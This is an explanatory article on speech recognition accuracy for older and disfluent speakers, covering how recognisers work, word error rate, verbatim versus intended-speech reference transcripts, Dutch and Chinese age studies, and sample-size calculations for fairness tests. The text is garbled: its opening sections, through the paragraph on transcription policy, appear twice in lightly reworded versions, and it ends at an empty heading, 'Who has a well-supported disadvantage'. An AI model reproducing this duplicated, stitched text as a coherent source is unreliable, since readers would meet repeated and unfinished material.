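# Speech recognition errors on older and disfluent speakers, and their effect on tools that assess people by their speech

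## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, converts recorded speech into written words. People use recognisers for captions and dictation, and developers have also built them into tools that assess the speaker, such as tests that look for signs of dementia in a spoken description of a picture, scoring systems for language exams, and software that rates job interviews. Many of these tools analyse only the recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser makes more errors on some people's speech than on others', their results may differ for reasons unrelated to their memory or their English. This concern applies especially to two overlapping groups, older people and people who hesitate often when they speak.

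### From sound to words

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. The software first cuts it into short overlapping frames and works out how strong the sound is at each pitch in each frame. In Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so it spans about 25 frames, and nothing in the frames marks where one word ends and the next begins.

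To turn frames into words, a speech recognizer uses both the vowels and consonants that the frames resemble and learned patterns of which words tend to follow which. "Tea" and "tee" sound identical, so only the learned patterns make "tea" the better guess after "a cup of".

For decades, engineers built speech recognisers from separate parts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes three: an acoustic model for the sounds, a language model for the word sequences, and a search procedure that looked for the best overall match. Most current recognisers are "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network learns the whole job from pairs of recordings and transcripts. The network learns to estimate P(C | X), the probability of a transcript C given the sound X.

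In a common version of this design the network has two halves. An encoder turns the frames into a compact representation of the sound. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a letter or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a probability, based on the sound and on what it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of those steps:

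P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

In each factor, X supplies the acoustic evidence and the earlier y's supply the expectation. Training uses recordings paired with transcripts and adjusts the network to make the correct next token more probable. OpenAI trained one version of Whisper this way on 680,000 hours of speech. The network learns whatever patterns are in its transcripts, including the transcribers' habits about what to leave out.

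Unusual speech could cause problems for both the acoustic part and the language part. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study of people who stutter, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a broken word such as "be-be-become" contains sounds that were rare in the acoustic part's training data, while "mom, mom, mom" is a sequence that the language part rates as unlikely.

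Recognisers differ in how much they rely on expectations about which words are likely. An older end-to-end method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), picks a label for each frame and treats the labels as independent of one another given the audio, so it learns no language model from its transcripts. Some recent recognisers instead use a decoder that is a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Systems that rely more on expectation tend to do better by the measure used in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of 86 recognisers. As of March 2026, at least six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings had a large language model as decoder, and the best CTC system came 34th.

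### Word error rate

That measure is the word error rate (WER). A person writes a reference transcript, and a program lines it up with the recogniser's output so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other. There are three sorts of change. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one. A deletion is a word that the speaker said and the output lacks. An insertion is an extra word in the output. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

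WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker drops one question partway through and asks another, saying "um did you where is my winter coat". The recogniser returns "where is it my winter code".

| Spoken | um | did | you | where | is | – | my | winter | coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | – | – | – | where | is | it | my | winter | code |
| Error | D | D | D | | | I | | | S |

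That makes three deletions, one insertion and one substitution against eight spoken words, so the WER is 5/8, or 62.5%. A WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but don't add to N. Jurafsky and Martin work through a 13-word utterance from a real phone call that was transcribed with ten errors, including "um" transcribed as "to", for a WER of 76.9%.

Word error rate counts every error equally, so leaving out "um" counts as much as transcribing "coat" as "code". Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers would generally like a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but that nobody has found one that suits every use. For a tool that looks for cognitive decline, it isn't obvious which words should weigh more, since "um" may be more informative than "coat".

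Evaluators also usually clean up both texts before comparing them. They remove capitals and punctuation, standardise spellings, and often delete filled pauses such as "um" and "uh". The Open ASR Leaderboard does this. In the coat example, it would leave seven words and four errors, a WER of 57.1%. Two recognisers that differ only in whether they keep each "um" therefore get the same score, so the leaderboard's figures don't show whether a recogniser transcribes hesitations.

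Error rates also vary widely between individual speakers, which an average doesn't show. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, ran one recogniser on five-minute samples from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, all recorded in a quiet room with good microphones. The average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%, a tenfold spread even though none of the men was old. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, and others measure bias by the group gap, the difference in error rate between two groups of speakers. Because individuals can differ this much, a gap based on only a handful of speakers per group is weak evidence about bias.

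### Disfluencies, and two correct transcripts

A disfluency is an interruption in the flow of speech. Romana, Koishida and Mower Provost (2023), in *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech*, sort disfluencies into five kinds, with these examples:

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | makes a hesitation sound | "And **um** I think one thing" |
| Partial word | breaks off inside a word | "**H-** how do you feel about that?" |
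| Repetition | says the same words again | "well **with my** with my grandmother" |
| Revision | replaces the words with different ones | "And uh **we were** I was fortunate" |
| Restart | abandons the phrase and begins a new one | "**If you** how long do you want to stay?" |

Kinds of disfluency can overlap. For example, "H- how" is both a partial word and a repetition. Everyone produces disfluencies, and mental effort may increase them. Some definitions, such as the one in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), also include silent pauses. WER doesn't count a missed silent pause as an error because the pause contains no word to delete.

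A transcriber can write down disfluent speech in two ways. A verbatim transcript keeps everything the person said: "and uh we were I was fortunate". An intended-speech transcript keeps only what the speaker meant to say: "and I was fortunate". Both are correct, but someone dictating an article wants the intended-speech version, while a speech therapist needs the verbatim one because it includes the hesitations.

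The choice of reference transcript determines what counts as an error. Suppose a speaker says "um did you where is my winter coat". One recogniser writes every word and another writes only "where is my winter coat", though neither misheard anything. Against a verbatim reference, the literal output has a word error rate of 0% and the clean one 37.5%, because it has three deletions in eight words. Against an intended-speech reference, the clean output has a rate of 0% and the literal one 60%, because it has three insertions against five reference words.

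Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, found the same reversal in real systems. They ran 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter and scored each output against both intended-speech and verbatim references. NVIDIA's Canary ranked first on intended speech, with a WER of 13.85%, and second on verbatim, with 21.95%. A CTC system, also from NVIDIA, ranked first on verbatim, with 17.20%, but fifth on intended speech, with 27.43%.

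The problem affects ordinary speakers as well. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) report in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that Whisper's WER on a set of TED talks ranges from 5.7% to 7.3% depending only on which reference transcript the scorer uses. On recorded meetings, they attribute about 60% of the reported WER to transcription style. That share looks to me more like an upper limit than a measurement, if only because they count the intended words missing from the output and attribute all the remaining errors to style, including extra words that nobody spoke.

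## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, converts recorded speech into written words. People use recognisers for captions and dictation, and developers have also built them into tools that assess the speaker, such as tests that look for signs of dementia in a spoken description of a picture, scoring systems for language exams, and software that rates job interviews. Many of these tools analyse only the recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser gets some people's words wrong more often than other people's, those people may receive different results for reasons unrelated to their memory or their English. This concern applies especially to two overlapping groups, older people and people who hesitate often when they speak.

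### From sound to words

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. The software first cuts it into short, overlapping frames and calculates how strong the sound is at each pitch in each frame. In Whisper, a free recogniser from OpenAI, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so it spans about 25 frames, and nothing in the frames marks where one word ends and the next begins.

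A speech recognizer turns frames into words using the vowels and consonants that the frames resemble and learned estimates of which words are likely to follow others. "Tea" and "tee" sound identical, so only these estimates make "tea" the better guess after "a cup of".

For decades, engineers built speech recognisers from separate parts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical recogniser as an acoustic model for the sounds, a language model for the word sequences, and a search procedure that looked for the best overall match. Most current recognisers are "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network does the whole job. It learns from pairs of recordings and transcripts to estimate P(C | X), the probability of a transcript C given the sound X.

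In a common version of this design the network has two halves. An encoder turns the frames into a compact representation of the sound. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a letter or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a probability, based on the sound and on what it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of those steps:

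P(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Each factor combines the acoustic evidence, X, with the expectation set by the earlier y's. Training uses recordings paired with transcripts and adjusts the network to make the correct next token more probable. OpenAI trained one version of Whisper this way on 680,000 hours of speech. A network trained this way learns whatever patterns are in its transcripts, including what the transcribers tend to leave out.

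Unusual speech could cause errors in both the acoustic and language parts of a recognizer. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study of people who stutter, that a broken word such as "be-be-become" gives the acoustic part sounds that were rare in its training data, while a repeated word, as in "mom, mom, mom", gives the language part a sequence it rates as unlikely.

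Recognisers differ in how much they rely on expectations about which words are likely. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), an older end-to-end method, picks a label for each frame and treats those labels as independent of one another given the sound, so it learns no language model from its transcripts. By contrast, some recent decoders are large language models already trained on huge amounts of text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks 86 recognisers, and those that rely more on expectation tend to do better by its measure. As of March 2026, at least six of the ten most accurate on short English recordings had a large language model as decoder, and the best CTC system came 34th.

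### Word error rate

That measure is the word error rate (WER). A person writes a reference transcript, and a program lines it up with the recogniser's output so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one. A deletion is a word that the speaker said and the output lacks. An insertion is an extra word in the output. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

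WER = (S + D + I) / N

A speaker might begin one question, drop it and ask another, as in "um did you where is my winter coat". The recogniser might return "where is it my winter code".

| Spoken | um | did | you | where | is | – | my | winter | coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | – | – | – | where | is | it | my | winter | code |
| Error | D | D | D | | | I | | | S |

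That makes three deletions, one insertion and one substitution against eight spoken words, so the WER is 5/8, or 62.5%. Insertions add to the errors without adding to N, so a WER can go above 100%. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example from a phone call, a 13-word utterance with ten errors (a WER of 76.9%), in which the system transcribed "um" as "to".

Every error counts equally, whether the system omits "um" or transcribes "coat" as "code". Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers would generally like a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have struggled to agree on one that suits every use. For a tool used to detect cognitive decline, it isn't obvious which words should get more weight, since "um" may be the informative one.

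Evaluators also usually standardise both texts before comparing them. They remove capitals and punctuation, make spellings consistent, and often delete filled pauses, which are hesitation sounds such as "um" and "uh". The Open ASR Leaderboard does this. In the coat example, this would leave seven words and four errors, a WER of 57.1%. With filled pauses removed, a recogniser gets the same score whether it keeps or drops every "um", so the leaderboard's figures don't show whether it transcribes hesitations.

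An average error rate can also conceal large differences between individual speakers. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, ran one recogniser on five-minute samples from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded with good microphones in a quiet room. The average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%, a more than tenfold difference. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, and others measure bias by the difference in error rate between two groups of speakers. Because individuals can differ this much, a comparison of only a handful of speakers per group is weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

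### Disfluencies, and two correct transcripts

A disfluency is an interruption in the flow of speech. Romana, Koishida and Mower Provost (2023), in *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech*, sort disfluencies into five kinds, with these examples:

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pause | makes a hesitation sound | "And *um* I think one thing" |
| Partial word | breaks off inside a word | "*H-* how do you feel about that?" |
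| Repetition | says the same words again | "well *with my* with my grandmother" |
| Revision | replaces the words with different ones | "And uh *we were* I was fortunate" |
| Restart | abandons the phrase and begins a new one | "*If you* how long do you want to stay?" |

Types of disfluency can overlap. For example, "H- how" is both a partial word and a repetition. Everyone produces disfluencies, and may produce more of them under mental effort. Some definitions, such as the one in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), include silent pauses. A silent pause contains no words, so leaving it out of a transcript does not affect WER.

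A transcriber can keep a speaker's disfluencies or leave them out. A verbatim transcript keeps everything the person said, such as "and uh we were I was fortunate". An intended-speech transcript keeps only what the speaker meant to say, in this case "and I was fortunate". Both are correct, but they suit different purposes. Someone dictating an article wants the clean text, while a speech therapist needs the hesitations.

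The choice of reference transcript determines what counts as an error. Suppose a speaker says "um did you where is my winter coat". One recogniser writes every word and another writes only "where is my winter coat", though neither has misheard anything. The literal output has a word error rate of 0% against a verbatim reference, and the clean output has 37.5% because it deletes three of the eight words. If the reference contains only the intended speech, the clean output has a rate of 0% and the literal one 60%, because it adds three words to a reference of five.

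Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, found the same thing in real systems. They ran 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter and scored each output against both intended-speech and verbatim references. NVIDIA's Canary ranked first on intended speech, with a WER of 13.85%, and second on verbatim, with 21.95%. A CTC system, also from NVIDIA, ranked first on verbatim, with 17.20%, and fifth on intended speech, with 27.43%.

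The choice of reference transcript also affects WER for people who don't stutter. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) scored Whisper on a set of TED talks and got a WER of 5.7% or 7.3%, depending only on the reference. On recorded meetings, they attributed about 60% of the reported WER to transcription style. That share is probably an upper limit, because they count the intended words missing from the output and attribute all the remaining errors to style, including extra words that nobody spoke.

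### Read and spontaneous speech

Recognisers make far fewer errors on read speech, which is read aloud from a text, than on spontaneous speech, which people compose while talking. Jurafsky and Martin collect error rates from around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties. Distant microphones account for some of the errors on dinner parties.

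The lowest average WER on the Open ASR Leaderboard was 5.42% in March 2026. Of the eight English test sets behind that average, two are audiobooks, several are speeches or prepared talks, and only one, a set of meetings, is labelled only "spontaneous". A patient describing a picture to a clinician is speaking spontaneously, so a recogniser transcribing the description will probably make more errors than the average suggests. For the same reason, a study that compared older people in conversation with younger people reading aloud could not separate the effect of age from the effect of the type of speech.

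### From transcript to score

A downstream tool takes the transcript or the recording as input and produces a score, label or decision about the speaker. CognoSpeak, an automated test for cognitive decline discussed in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, is a typical example. Whisper transcribes the recorded answers, and software then extracts measurable properties of the words and the voice, called features. A classifier uses these features to label the speaker as a "case", which covers dementia and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), or a "control", which means neither. MCI is a measurable decline in thinking or memory that falls short of dementia. The developers also fine-tuned language models to do the classifying, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller, more specific set of data.

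Some tools analyse the audio directly, so transcription errors cannot affect them. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* describes one such system alongside a text-based one, which is exposed to these errors. *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) lists substituted words, omitted words and invented text (words that nobody spoke) among the faults that can distort signs of dementia. Romana and colleagues had found an example in earlier work with Parkinson's patients. The recogniser deleted disfluencies, so a model that predicted scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a common screening test, could not use them.

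Two figures describe how well a test sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial, gives real counts for an old blood-sugar test for diabetes:

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 56 | 49 |
| Test negative | 14 | 461 |
| Total | 70 | 510 |

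Sensitivity is 56/70, or 80%, and specificity is 461/510, or 90.4%. Nearly half of the 105 people who tested positive did not have diabetes, because people without diabetes far outnumbered those with it. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* includes a 2015 Japanese speech test for MCI that had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 75%. At that specificity, about 20 of the test's 81 healthy participants were wrongly flagged as having MCI.

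Recognition errors could lower either figure. If the recogniser drops the hesitations of a man with MCI, his transcript reads more fluently than he spoke, and the tool may miss his impairment. If it garbles a healthy woman's words, the tool may flag her as impaired. But groups can also get unequal results on tests that don't use speech recognition. The ethnic-minority participants in the CognoSpeak study were all cognitively healthy, yet only 52.5% of them reached the normal threshold on the MoCA, which a clinician gives with pen and paper. On another paper test, 96.5% of the same people passed.

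### Five claims

The argument that speech-based tools treat older and disfluent speakers badly depends on five claims. Evidence for one does little to support the others, and any one could be false even if the rest are true.

1. Recognition is less accurate for these speakers. A fair comparison has to hold the type of speech and the type of reference transcript constant.
2. The causes are known. Age, hesitation, illness and poor recordings often come together, and a higher WER doesn't tell them apart.
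3. The errors change results. A tool might lose a tenth of someone's words and return the same label, or lose three hesitations and return a different one.
4. The changes are unfair. That depends on what the score is for and what happens to the person who gets it.
5. Remedies work. A fix has to improve the result for the speaker, and a lower WER can come from deleting the very hesitations a clinician needs.

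## Is speech recognition less accurate for older people?

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked at published comparisons and found no consistent answer to whether speech recognisers are more accurate for older or younger adults. Researchers do agree that recognisers make more errors on children's speech than on adults'.

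The studies also use different age cutoffs for "older speakers". Some include everyone over 50, while others start at 65 or 75. A result for older speakers may therefore describe people in late middle age or people in their eighties.

### A Dutch recogniser from 2021

Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that a Dutch recogniser made more errors on older adults than on teenagers. They trained the recogniser, an older type with separate acoustic and language models, on 483 hours of speech from people aged 18 to 65, then tested it on people mostly outside that range. The test recordings included 63 teenagers aged 12 to 16 and 68 adults aged 65 and over, all native speakers from the Netherlands. On read speech, the word error rate was 18.4% for the teenagers and 24.2% for the older adults. When people talked to a machine, it was 35.3%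 for the teenagers and 39.5% for the older adults. Children aged 7 to 11 had the highest error rates, at 35.3% on read speech and 43.4% when talking to a machine.

The test recordings contained no native speakers of working age, so this comparison is between older people and teenagers. Feng and colleagues suggest that speech recognition may have been most accurate for teenagers because they sound most like the adults in the training data, but they did not test this.

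Most of the gap on read speech comes from one region. The table shows the WER for read speech in four Dutch regions and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The training data included no Flemish accents.

| Region | Teenagers | Aged 65 and over | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.8% | 17.0% | +0.2 |
| Transitional | 22.9% | 23.7% | +0.8 |
| West | 19.3% | 20.8% | +1.5 |
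| South | 17.9% | 35.7% | +17.8 |
| Flanders | 40.5% | 29.9% | −10.6 |

In three of the four Dutch regions, the recogniser was almost as accurate for older speakers as for teenagers. In the South, its error rate was twice as high for older speakers as for teenagers, but in Flanders it was lower. Feng and colleagues conclude that older people in the Netherlands typically have stronger regional accents than the young. They also point to the Dutch "ch" sound, which southerners pronounce differently and the recogniser often got wrong.

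Accent explains less of the gap when people talked to the machine. In that setting, recognition was worse for the older speakers by 8.6 points in the South, 4.8 in the West and 3.7 in the transitional region, but slightly better for them in the North. Age may have contributed to those differences, and so may unfamiliarity with talking to machines.

Results varied more among the older readers than among the teenagers. Feng and colleagues listened to some of the older readers whose WER was above 50% and thought they articulated less clearly, possibly because they were over 75. This impression comes from a few recordings, but it suggests that the 24.2% average combines many people whom the recogniser transcribed well with a few whom it transcribed very poorly.

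### Newer recognisers and two very different results

Newer recognisers make almost no errors on some older speakers. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven widely used systems on WildASR, a set of difficult recordings they had built. The recordings of older speakers came from two existing collections, one English and one Chinese. For Chinese, the paper reports the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but counts characters instead of words, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The last column of the table gives results for Chinese speakers with regional accents, who were not selected for age.

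| Recogniser | Older English speakers (WER) | Older Chinese speakers (CER) | Chinese regional accents (CER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Scribe V1 | 0.8% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1% | 36.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 52.6% | 49.9% |
| Nova 2 | 2.9% | 51.6% | 59.2% |

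The English and Chinese samples differ in age, speaking style and dialect, so comparing them cannot separate their effects or show that old age harms recognition in Chinese but not in English. The English speakers were aged 50 and over and read sentences aloud. The Chinese speakers were between 75 and 85 and were having conversations, and many had regional accents.

Both samples also lack a matched group of younger speakers. The closest comparison is with other recordings that Tay and colleagues ran through the same seven systems. The average error rate was 4.1% on general English read speech, compared with about 1.3% for the older English speakers. On general Chinese conversation it was 14.6%, compared with about 39.5% for the older Chinese speakers. The Chinese difference is large, but the two sets of conversations also differ in accent, topic and recording equipment.

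Two other features of WildASR could have raised the Chinese figures. To reduce the influence of dialect, Tay and colleagues hand-picked the older speakers' clips in which an ageing voice was the most noticeable feature, which probably left them with voices that sound older than average. The clips were also only a few seconds long, and very short clips give a recogniser little context for guessing a word. In a separate test on Chinese utterances of fewer than six characters, from speakers of no particular age, the same systems had error rates between 21.4% and 57.6%.

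### Conversations with people over 75

The Chinese clips came from *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the few large collections of conversation between very old people. The researchers recorded 202 people aged 75 to 85 talking in pairs in quiet rooms at care facilities. Most conversations lasted around 35 minutes. They tested several existing recognisers on the recordings. Whisper's character error rate (CER) was between 55.8% and 92.2%, depending on model size. Paraformer, which was trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese, had a CER of 14.9%.

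Both recognisers transcribed speech from the same older people, so age alone can't explain why one made almost four times as many errors as the other. Chen and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training data included too few older voices. Whisper may instead be poor at transcribing accented Chinese conversation from speakers of any age. We can't tell which explanation is right without data from younger speakers in the same setting.

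Recognition errors among these older speakers increased with the strength of their regional accent. Chen and colleagues also trained recognisers from scratch on only these older speakers' recordings. The best recogniser had a character error rate (CER) of 20.7% on speakers with no regional accent, 33.0% on those with a light accent and 64.3% on those with a heavy one.

Error rates are much lower on a second Chinese collection of speech from people of similar age. *WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 33.7 hours of speech from 619 online videos of people aged roughly 70 to 95. The medium-sized Whisper model had a CER of 23.4% on this collection, compared with 60.5% on SeniorTalk. This may be because people in online videos speak more clearly than those recorded at care facilities.

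Wang and colleagues also broke down the errors by age. They used their most accurate recogniser, after further training on the same collection.

| Age | Sentences tested | CER |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

The character error rate (CER) does not rise steadily between ages 70 and 85, but it increases after that. This is the most direct evidence that recognition gets worse in very old age, though it is weak. The 30 sentences in the oldest band contain 254 characters, so the CER of 24.4% represents about 62 errors, and one or two speakers could account for most of them. The researchers also had to estimate ages from video titles, on-screen text and how people looked and sounded. In the same test, the CER was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. This difference is larger than any between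 the age bands below 85, so a band with more men would have a higher CER for that reason alone.

European studies of older people in conversation are smaller, but their results are more favourable. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) recorded ten Dutch adults aged 65 and over talking to a chatbot about health and daily life. The best of the eight recognisers tested, Whisper Large V3, had a WER of 6%, or 12% when filled pauses, capitals and punctuation were counted. The sample is only 11 minutes long, and the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which probably favours Whisper.

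They also tested the same model on 200 sentences that Dutch people aged 60 and over had read aloud. With capitals and punctuation included, the WER was 4%. The published figure for the whole Dutch part of that collection, which covers all ages, is also 4%, so there was no sign of an age gap in reading aloud.

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), three Whisper models had word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1% on spontaneous speech from older people. These rates are ordinary for spontaneous speech, since *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports 5% to 12% for the most accurate current system on such speech in general.

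### Studies with younger and older speakers

The fairest test gives younger and older people the same task in the same conditions. *How ready is speech-to-text for psychological language research?* (2024) comes close to this. It compares automatic transcripts with human-corrected ones for 100 younger and 92 older adults, who spoke freely in two tasks in fairly quiet surroundings. Word error rates ranged from 2.50% to 3.36%, and the transcripts were slightly less accurate for the younger adults.

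The human correctors started from the automatic transcripts, as in the Dutch chatbot study, so they may have missed some errors. Missed errors would lower the figures for both groups, though, and are unlikely to reverse the comparison. A more serious limit is that people who volunteer for psychology studies are probably healthier than average for their age. The result applies to older adults who can comfortably complete a speaking task and may not extend to patients at a memory clinic.

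Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, also found lower error rates among older groups. They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They focused on two features of the dialect but included age in every analysis. The three older groups generally had lower WERs than the youngest, and every statistically significant difference was in that direction.

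These results are weak evidence about old age. The interviews come from eight collections, recorded between 1966 and 2019, and each has its own age bands. For example, the second-youngest group covers people aged 20 to 29 in the Washington recordings but 30 to 50 in those from Atlanta. An apparent age effect may therefore reflect differences in decade, city or microphone, and Mojarad and Tang warn against reading the results as effects of age itself. In Washington, the youngest group was under 20, so part of the pattern may be that recognisers do badly on very young speakers.

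Models that combine speech input with a large language model also seem to handle a range of voices. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) covers eight such models, most of which transcribed consistently well across demographic groups, with the largest drop on accented speech. Several were poor at guessing that a speaker was elderly, but transcribing speech does not require knowing the speaker's age.

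### Why the studies disagree

Herron and colleagues argue that studies reach different conclusions mainly because of their methods. Most research finds that different recognisers tend to be biased against the same groups, so when studies of the same groups disagree, the likely cause is how the researchers chose and compared their speakers. This seems right for much of the evidence above, although the studies also cover several languages and use recognisers built years apart.

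A false age gap can appear when age groups also differ in other ways. Herron and colleagues found an example in Fair-speech, a collection of recordings of 593 paid participants giving commands to a smart speaker. In the raw data, people aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than every other age group. The researchers were suspicious of this result because voices change little in middle age. When they compared only groups that were alike in gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background, the age difference disappeared.

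The reanalysis shows that an unbalanced sample can produce an age gap that has nothing to do with age. It can't show whether recognisers do worse on old adults, because Fair-speech contains none. An unbalanced sample can also hide a real gap. In the Dutch study, women made up two thirds of the older group but only half of the teenagers, and the recogniser did better on women. With equal numbers of older men and women, the older group's WER on read speech would have been about 25.1% instead of 24.2%.

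How closely to match the groups depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether ageing itself causes errors should compare people with the same accents and health. But the patients who take a memory test will vary in accent and health, so a carefully matched sample of healthy volunteers could lead the test's developer to expect too few errors.

**Averaging by utterance.** Many studies average the WER over all the utterances in a group, which gives talkative people more weight. Suppose a group has two members. One contributes 90 utterances with a WER of 5%, and the other contributes 10 with a WER of 45%. The average over utterances is 9%, but the average over people is 25%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging over people:

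M(group) = (1 / number of speakers) × sum of each speaker's average WER

Averaging errors by utterance would understate older speakers' difficulties if those who are hardest to recognise also say the least, as someone in poor health might. Utterances from one person also resemble each other, so a statistical test that treats 1,000 utterances from ten people as 1,000 independent observations will make the results look far more certain than they are.

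**Different ways of expressing the gap.** Besides subtracting one group's WER from another's, researchers use a relative measure, which compares a group with everyone in the test:

Relative error = 100 × (M(group) − M(everyone)) / M(everyone)

The answer depends heavily on the comparison group. In the Dutch study, the average WER on read speech was 26.1% for all native speakers from the Netherlands and 24.2% for older adults. The older adults' relative error, meaning the percentage difference from the average, was therefore about −7%. They did better than average only because the average includes young children. Their error rate was 32% higher than the teenagers'. Some researchers measure unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest relative errors. Here that would be about 65 percentage points, but it would describe the gap between children and teenagers and would not use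 the older adults' result.

Relative figures can also make small differences look large. A rise in WER from 1% to 2% is a 100% increase, but it means one more error per hundred words.

**Too few speakers.** Individuals vary so much that small groups can differ by chance, as the tenfold spread among Wormald and Harrington's thirteen young men suggests. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each group needs:

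n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers in the same group. The two z values come from standard statistical tables. They depend on what risk of a false alarm the researchers will accept and how sure they want to be of finding a real gap.

For a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, with the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, Herron and colleagues get about 35 speakers per group:

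2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

They describe this as a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, but 1.96 is the value for a two-sided test. A one-sided test uses 1.645 and needs only about 28 speakers. The larger sample size is the better guide here because studies have found age gaps in both directions.

With the same spread between speakers, a study needs about 141 people per group to detect a gap of 5 points, and nearly 900 per group to detect a gap of 2 points. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it improves the estimate of that person's WER but doesn't reduce the differences between people.

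By this standard, the Dutch study was too small to reliably detect an overall gap of 5.8 points. That would take about 105 speakers per group, if they varied as much as in the example, and the study had 63 and 68. Detecting the 17.8-point gap in the South would take only about a dozen speakers per group, and the study had 19 teenagers and 16 older adults there. So the evidence that recognition is less accurate for older southerners is stronger than the evidence that it is less accurate for older people in general.

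With 100 younger and 92 older adults, the study was large enough to detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. That is 1.2 percentage points if individual word error rates had a standard deviation of 3 points. The study would almost certainly have detected a large disadvantage for its older speakers.

Data on people over 75 are rarely adequate. SeniorTalk has plenty of speakers but no younger ones to compare them with, and WildElder has too little speech from people over 85. Herron and colleagues also suggest removing speakers with extreme error rates, so that one unusual person does not distort a small group's average. I would be wary of doing this with older people. If a recogniser works well for most 85-year-olds but fails completely for a few, those few may have an illness that affects their speech, and removing them would hide the recogniser's failures.

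### Who has a well-supported disadvantage

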